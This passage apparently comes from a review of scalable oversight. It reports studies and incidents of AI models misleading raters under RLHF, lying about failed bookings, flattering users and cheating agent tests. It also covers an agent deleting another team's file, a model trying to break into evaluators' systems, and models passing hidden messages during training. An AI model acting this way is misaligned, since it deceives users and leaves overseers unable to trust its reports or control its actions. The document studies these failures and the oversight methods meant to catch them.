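A later inspection of the code changed what these results mean. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the program had cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

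When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever answer was correct. They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and made other changes such as having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it.

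To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had kept it low. But accuracy did not fall during training, although it had in their first rerun. This is hard to reconcile with the re-analysis's claim that missing information explains all of the reward hacking, since the information was still missing. The older model or some other detail of the set-up must have contributed to the fall.

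A version of the re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, and that withholding the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat convincing, because a reward model without the passage is like a supervisor who can't observe the relevant fact. But the original paper presented its results as a product of ordinary RLHF, and a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would fix the inputs.

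The human measurements still hold for the models that people judged. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their rerun can't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. If they had, by as much as in the original study, wrong answers that people approve would still fall from about 24% of all outputs to about 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Users would be misled less often, but a person checking the outputs would catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

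The problem with the programming task was milder. About 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model's programs could not exceed 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the programming result, and they did not rerun the task.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge a stranger's conversation, users judge their own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. They wrote four kinds of situation in which they expected problems, and generated about 128,000 different openings for them. The held-back measures were records from the simulation, such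 as whether a user did something harmful, and another model's assessment of the chatbot's behaviour.

In one situation, a user wants to book a trip and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool's error message and tends to give a thumbs down if the chatbot reports it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a real deployment, the user would discover the lie later, but the thumbs up would already be in the training data.

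In another situation, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users rewarded encouragement and others rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still advising the others properly. This is the two-faced policy from the two-hospital example. The descriptions initially hinted that these users were gullible, but the effect remained when the researchers removed the hints. People could also read the descriptions, so the cue was less opaque than the shading of an X-ray.

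Several remedies had disappointing results. Using ordinary safety examples for up to 75% of the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about whether bookings had succeeded to discouraging users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

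The experiment is weak evidence of how common such behaviour would be, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It is better evidence that training can find a small group of exploitable judges if one exists. The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about addiction or violence, hard to justify ethically. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between users and paid raters, and accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

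### Measurements that can be falsified

A judge can also be a set of instruments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something good happened, but can all be wrong together. When the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

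One collection turns the fictional SmartVault into short Python programs. A robber and a protector change the contents of a vault, and three measurements report its maximum hardness, maximum shine and whether its description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of equal hardness, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. The second collection has stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. In some of them, the AI forges a bank's website for the auditor. The third concerns edited pieces of text. The fourth contains programs with tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, but still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

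Each collection also has easy examples whose measurements are always right. The task is to use these, together with the harder examples and their measurements, to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing the true outcomes of the hard examples. On the stories, a detector trained on the true outcomes was nearly perfect, and the methods that did not use those outcomes fell well short of it. These methods did better than simple baselines on three of the collections. On the programs, no method gained much over the baselines.

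Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the examples themselves, so no model learned to tamper in this study, and it doesn't show how often training would produce tampering. The collections let researchers compare ways of detecting tampering on cases where they already know whether it occurred. The examples that use programs most closely resemble a problem developers already have, but each one includes the tests, which a model writing code would not normally see.

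### Time, training and stronger judges

Raters in the study by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for each reading question, which is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, and they used all of it both before and after the model was trained. On each program, they spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed before training and 558 afterwards, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. A drop in effort therefore doesn't explain their additional errors. More time might well have prevented many of them, because the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. The study shows that training can lead a model to mislead raters who are short of time, but not how much it could mislead raters who have longer.

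The raters had relevant skills and were paid more for correct verdicts. Those judging answers were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and those judging programs were experienced in Python. The researchers dismissed 10 of the first 45 people hired for the questions and 10 of the first 20 for the programs, including those who simply agreed with the model or cheated. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question set-ups, and for 90% in the programming set-up. With only ten people judging programs, that last result is just statistically significant (p = 0.049). None of the raters had the expertise of, say, a professional who reviews code for security flaws.

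Weak reward models explain part of the effect, since larger ones and more data raise the peak in true quality. But using a stronger judge doesn't remove it, since an 8-billion-parameter model fooled the far more capable GPT-4.1. True quality has fallen under heavy optimisation with old and new models, with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and with several sizes of judge. This is the best-supported result here, but it concerns learned judges that stay fixed during training. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting new human feedback during training kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. New feedback doesn't correct the human judges' own mistakes, however.

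The evidence that people become worse at spotting errors is narrower. It comes from two tasks and models from 2023, and the question-answering results depended on missing information. The programming result is stronger because a program that passes only easy tests is a common kind of flawed work and the students could run the code themselves. A convincing repeat would give a current model complete inputs and have experienced reviewers judge its work with as much time as they would take in their jobs.

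Even that experiment's task would be artificial in one respect. To count the judges' mistakes, researchers need the right answers, so they choose problems that somebody can check and then limit what the judge sees, knows or has time for. They can't tell from this design whether a judge who lacks time fails in the same way as one who lacks the concepts to understand the work.

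## Observations of deployed systems

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company that releases a model to the public usually has no separate record of the right answers. It relies on users' ratings, complaints, logs and its staff's impressions, and learns about a flaw only if one of these reveals it. In April 2025, users' ratings of a new version of ChatGPT looked good, but some of OpenAI's staff had doubts, and the company followed the ratings.

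### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update to its GPT-4o model with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

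OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer a point and a half higher. The frank answer scores higher overall as long as signals like these ratings make up less than 40% of the total reward. A change that gives them 25% is harmless on its own, as is one that gives them 20%. Together, the two changes give them 45%, and the flattering answer scores higher.

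The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests for deployment tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results from the tests and user trial, and released the model because users had responded well.

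OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

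The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to training. The expert testers relied on their own sense of how the model should behave, and theirs was the only check that gave the right indication.

This is good evidence that user approval can diverge from quality in a deployed product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no measurement of each change's effect.

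Flattery is also only a partly opaque cue. Anyone can see that an answer is full of praise, which helps explain why OpenAI found the problem within a weekend. Users have a harder time telling whether the praise is deserved. Someone told that her business plan is brilliant has little to compare this with, but a reviewer who reads a hundred such conversations will notice that the model calls every plan brilliant. If the update had made the model give slightly wrong advice about drug interactions in a pleasant tone, the ratings could have looked just as good, and two days of monitoring would probably not have exposed the errors.

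OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when trials with users look good. A stranger quirk got through a year later. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and that it scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, which did the same. A developer can measure this problem by counting a word, but most errors of judgement can't be measured that way.

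### How often agents cheat

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can satisfy the check on its work without doing the work, for example by altering a test so that a broken program passes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

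*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports extremes that are even further apart, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

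These figures come from test scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. A user's ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat, or different ones, so a score of 8% doesn't mean that the model cheats on 8% of the tasks people give it. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same scenarios.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit how it may search. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to break the rules in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. More capable models did not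 consistently cheat more or less. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it put code on an outside service and used that code to try to break into AISI's own systems, which triggered a security alert.

A closer audit can find far more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models and from what each audit counted, so the difference doesn't measure how much the earlier audits missed. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic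 failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test software.

How often agents cheat depends as much on the setting as on the model, so no single figure can summarise it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

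There is less evidence about ordinary use. One study that Rogero cites searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the tests and reviews of their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints. An automatic classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests, and it rated the harm as negligible or minor in about four fifths of all the complaints. Nobody has verified these incidents, and the collection can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur because it doesn't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

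People can check most of this cheating, unlike the shading in an X-ray, because an engineer who reads the log will see and understand the deleted file or the altered test. The danger is that nobody reads the log and training then rewards the result. The cheating is still relevant to opaque cues because it shows that current models exploit the difference between passing a check and doing the task. They might do the same with cues that people can't check.

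### Why the counts miss hidden flaws

These counts include only cases that a person or a program detected. AISI used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms, tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool detected. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover cases the tool missed. NIST therefore presents its figures as a record of what the tool detected and makes no absolute claim about how any model behaves.

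A standard way to estimate how much a search has missed is to compare the lists of two reviewers. If one finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 20 cases are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. But the estimate assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a case the first one missed as one the first found. If there are another hundred cases that neither could recognise, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 60. Hidden flaws are by definition cases that reviewers can't recognise, so agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of how many there are.

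Trends in the counts can also mislead. In the invented example below, reviewers notice 90% of visible flaws and 5% of hidden ones. Training then removes 90% of the visible flaws and none of the hidden ones.

| | Real cases before | Noticed before | Real cases after | Noticed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws | 100 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden flaws | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 95 | 110 | 14 |

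The number of noticed cases falls by 85%, while the actual number falls by only 45%. This improvement helps users, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that few flaws remain or that most of the remaining ones are visible.

Asking a model what it did does not reliably reveal what people cannot check. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

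Even conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed if nobody is looking where it happens. In 2026, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator privileges. Rogero reports that the company found out only because the system crashed. The messages were readable throughout. A flaw that takes expert knowledge to recognise and doesn't crash anything could go unnoticed for much longer.

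None of this shows that hidden flaws are common. The counts are compatible with a large number of them and with almost none.

### When tired reviewers supply the reward

The share of flaws that people notice can also fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires, and that training can make this worse.

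They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. People get used to pressing "approve" and get less practice at the task itself, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators of a reliable machine lose the skills they need when it fails.

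The developer may then treat these approvals as evidence of success and train the next version on them. Tired reviewers tend to accept plans that read fluently, so training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Such summaries and plans make it harder for the next reviewer to stay alert, so her approvals are even less reliable as evidence.

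Fatigue alone would not make flaws more common. If a tired reviewer approves nearly everything, her approvals no longer favor any kind of work, so the share of flawed work stays the same. A mistaken reviewer makes hidden flaws more common only if she approves flawed work more often than correct work. A tired reviewer might do this if the flawed plan leaves out an awkward complication and is therefore quicker to read. The loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe requires both a less attentive reviewer and a model that learns what an inattentive reviewer likes.

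There is some evidence for each part of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite work in which users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. The GPT-4o update shows that a developer may put users' ratings into the reward. But Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop as a possibility, and nobody has followed one through several versions of a deployed agent. Training on tasks that a program can check would also bypass the tired reviewer, at least for those tasks.

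Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise a long series of actions while the agent is carrying them out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The first argument is stronger. Part of their evidence for lasting harm is a measurement of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a very different task from reviewing an agent's work.

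The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. An employer can also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This measures attention directly, but only for errors that somebody knew how to plant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

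### Handing over alignment research

Some AI companies hope to have agents do much of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next one is safe. Their work would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). In May 2026, four researchers at the UK institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that this plan could fail even if none of the agents sabotages the work. They expect the assessment to look convincing and be badly wrong.

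Some researchers use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically wrong ways. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define one. It is harder to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much more capable one, and human judgement about this is systematically wrong. Researchers still have to make such judgements, because they can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do great harm and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes.

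If agents are trained on reviewers' approval, the mistakes they still make will mostly be ones that reviewers miss, as in the controlled studies of raters. Bowkis and colleagues think further training could make these mistakes even harder to spot.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it knows it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. This is easy to correct once someone notices, but less obvious clues could also reveal a test. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from its style, for example, and a reviewer would not normally check for that. Later generations of agents might rely on arguments or learned rules of thumb that people can't follow.

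Even a set of papers that are all sound can lead to a wrong conclusion if someone combines them badly. Imagine ten papers, each of which makes it twice as likely that a new agent is safe relative to the chance that it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would give odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now let all ten depend on the same theory of how agents behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong after reading the papers, and they tell us nothing in that case, the chance of scheming is

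0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

about fifty times as high. Every paper can be correct about its own results and its own uncertainty, and the error arises only when someone treats them as independent.

Agents make this problem worse because copies of the same model share their training, so they tend to share blind spots. They can also produce far more papers than a human team, with more connections to track. An assessor could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

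Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on poor evidence, that light was carried by a substance called the luminiferous aether. If human research also has many shared assumptions and errors that reviewers miss, it isn't obvious that handing the work to agents makes things worse.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that the same kinds of error occur in human research, but they answer that errors by agents will probably be harder to find, for the reasons above. They also argue that errors about powerful AI systems may be harder to recover from than past errors in science. The theory of the aether did little damage before physicists gave it up, following the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A mistaken assessment of a powerful AI system could lead a company to deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake, and there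 might be no chance to try again.

The second answer is a reason for caution about any safety assessment, whoever writes it, so it doesn't help a company choose between people and agents. That choice depends on the first answer, for which the evidence is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current agents produce convincing but false proofs and exaggerate how much work they have finished. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But Bowkis and colleagues also say that many of these errors are currently fairly easy to catch, and they don't compare error rates in human and AI research that has passed the same review. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, so they differ from agents in that respect only by degree.

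Such a comparison is possible on a small scale. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how they continue it with what the human team did. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with agents' help. Training agents to do this research well is a separate problem. Bowkis and colleagues see two main approaches, which are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skills carrying over, or to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check.

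## Helping the judge with critiques, debate and AI-assisted rating

Breaking a hard judgement into parts only helps if someone can find the parts that matter. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that such a contract achieves what the client wanted, and training would require many such checks. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether they really are a flaw.

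Most of the time a judge saves comes from not having to search for the problem. Suppose one page of a 3,000-page contract contains a clause that lets the other side leave without paying. A lawyer who reads 30 pages at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. If someone gives her the page number, she can find and read the clause in a few minutes.

### Critiques

In the simplest version, a model writes an answer, a critic (often a copy of the same model) lists its faults, and a person reads both before rating the answer. The developer trains the model on these ratings and can also train the critic to find faults that people confirm. Shah and colleagues describe a study in which written critiques helped people notice problems in summaries, and another in which raters with a trained critic caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without one. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers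 and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the code study, people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

Critiques seem to help most when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review court filings about unpaid debts. Accuracy rose most on questions that otherwise required searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The reviewers sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they caught most of its mistakes.

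A contract can also be flawed because something is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts an invented citation, which a reader can look up, with an overlooked precedent. A reader can't see an omission in the document itself and has to redo the work to find it. A critic can redo the work with little effort, and once it names a missing clause, a lawyer can judge whether the contract needs it. But if the critic raises no objection, the lawyer can't tell whether the contract is complete or the critic missed the gap too.

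Critiques, debate and AI-assisted rating require a flaw that the critic can put into words and the judge can recognise. A critic whose only evidence is many faint correlations has nothing to point to. Training could make this worse if the critic is rewarded when the judge accepts an objection. It would then get no reward for a correct objection that the judge can't follow, and would learn to raise other objections instead.

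### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In iterated amplification, a person takes a question slightly too hard for her to answer alone, splits it into easier questions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. With this better model as her assistant, she can take on a harder question, and the process repeats.

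To find out whether a client can leave a contract within a year, for example, a lawyer might ask which clauses deal with leaving, what penalties they impose, and whether any other clause overrides them. If each question is split into three, four levels deep, the answer depends on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 small pieces of work. If each piece is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, that answer is right only about 30% of the time. The method therefore needs a way to catch errors before they spread.

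Recursive reward modelling uses AI helpers to judge work rather than produce it. The developer uses RLHF to train agents on tasks that people can rate unaided, such as summarising a clause or finding every cross-reference. A lawyer then uses these agents to rate whole contracts, and her ratings train an agent that writes contracts. That agent can help people evaluate harder work, such as a merger plan. According to Shah and colleagues, the difficulty with recursive reward modelling is deciding which simpler tasks to train the helpers on, while the difficulty with amplification is that a person must at first combine the answers.

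People who see only a small part of an argument may also judge it badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments in which each judge saw a single step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also show that extra checks make people more likely to reject a true claim, because each check is another chance for error. If a person errs in 2% of checks and rejects a claim after any failed check, she will reject a true claim about 64% of the time after 50 checks.

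Splitting a question can also destroy the cue. Suppose each of the last twenty purchases on a bank card multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.3. Together they multiply the odds by about 190, assuming the factors are independent. But someone who asks about each purchase separately will hear twenty times that it looks normal, and will conclude that nothing is wrong. Helpers that reported the factor of 1.3 for each purchase would preserve the information, but the person could not check those numbers.

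### Debate

A person may be unable to tell whether a critique is correct, so debate adds a reply to the critique, a reply to that reply, and so on. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If one copy gives an answer it has reason to think is wrong, the other copy probably has the same reason and can win by pointing it out.

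*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. The reviewing debater claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding debater defends it by tracing the calculation step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library function, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number, not understand the whole change.

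A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If each claim rests on ten others and the tree is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom. Amplification would have to evaluate all of them, unless it had learned shortcuts. In a debate, the opponent chooses the weakest supporting claim at each level, so after six choices the judge has a single claim to check. If the original claim is false, either one of its supporting claims is false or they don't support it, and a good opponent will direct the debate to that flaw.

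Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this idea more precise. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly, such as Sudoku. Shah and colleagues match P with having people demonstrate good answers, and NP with having people rate a model's answers. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a position halfway through a game of Hex on a large board. A spectator may be unable to do this, but if two perfect players finish the game, the spectator only has to see who wins.

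Real debaters are not perfect, and Shah and colleagues say that debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one. A dishonest debater might say that a clause covers contractors in one line of argument and deny it in another. The judge sees only one line, and so misses the contradiction. One remedy is cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the debate so far. If the copy contradicts the opponent, the opponent is penalised. In theory this extends debate to NEXP, a still larger class of problems.

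Neither rule helps with a cue that the debaters can't express. Two copies of a model may both be able to tell from an X-ray's shading that a patient is ill, but if neither can describe what it noticed, the judge never hears about it. Copies also share blind spots, so one may miss the other's errors.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An opponent can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a quick test can show that a number with several hundred digits has a divisor other than 1 and itself without finding one, and finding one may be impractical. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no such divisor, splits the possible divisors into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but neither debater knows which. If only one is false, an opponent who has to pick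 one range to challenge has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this case the opponent could present the quick test instead, but a false claim about a contract or an experiment may not have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

An earlier fix, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a much more powerful dishonest one. But the coding debater would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. This loses the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge can focus on a small part of the argument.

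Prover-estimator debate keeps the tree but changes who chooses the path through it. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so he no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. If her program fails in a way that neither of them can locate, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without using much more computation than Alice.

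This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can defeat a good argument by doubting many of its parts a little. If an argument needs twenty independent claims to be true, and each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has an 82% chance of being right. If Bob puts each claim at 95%, that falls to 36%, and Alice may be unable to show that his estimates are four percentage points too low. If the argument needs only twelve of the twenty claims, the conclusion is almost certain either way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion, and an honest prover needs at least one stable argument to be sure of winning. For an argument about a program, this could mean providing many overlapping tests, so that the argument doesn't depend on any single one.

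A true claim with only unstable arguments loses, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good work. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability. The original proof of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. A version from July 2026 corrects the error by using the probability of each part on its own.

Bob's probabilities could also reflect knowledge that he can't put into words. A model that has learned thousands of slight signs of bad code might give a function a 60% chance of working without being able to name any of them. I think this makes prover-estimator debate more promising for opaque cues than ordinary debate. However, in the theory, human answers to the simplest questions count as correct. If people would predictably misjudge those questions, a debater would have to predict their mistakes to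 win.

### Judges who can't read the text

Most early debate experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that were guaranteed to be genuine. The rest of the passage stood in for facts that a judge can't observe.

Shah and colleagues summarise the experiments on debate. In two studies from 2022, one or two rounds of debate between people did not make judges more accurate by a statistically significant amount. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported better results with language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. They had the debaters write several arguments and use the most promising one, but did not train them. *Training Language Models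 to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training a model by having it debate copies of itself raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out a weakness in an earlier comparison, where the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in about 90% of the cases where the consultant defends the right answer and about 10% of the others. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 50%, so almost any method would look good by comparison. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better than consultancy.

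### Judges who see everything but reason less well

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. In many of these tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not do significantly better than asking the weak judge for its own answer.

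This differs from what Khan and colleagues found earlier that year, but the two results are compatible. A judge who hasn't read a story can do little better than guess, and a genuine quotation from it may settle the question. In mathematics, the judge already has the facts and can try to solve the problem. The debaters can add only reasoning, which helps only if the judge can follow it. The gains in the reading experiments also shrink when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding evidence.

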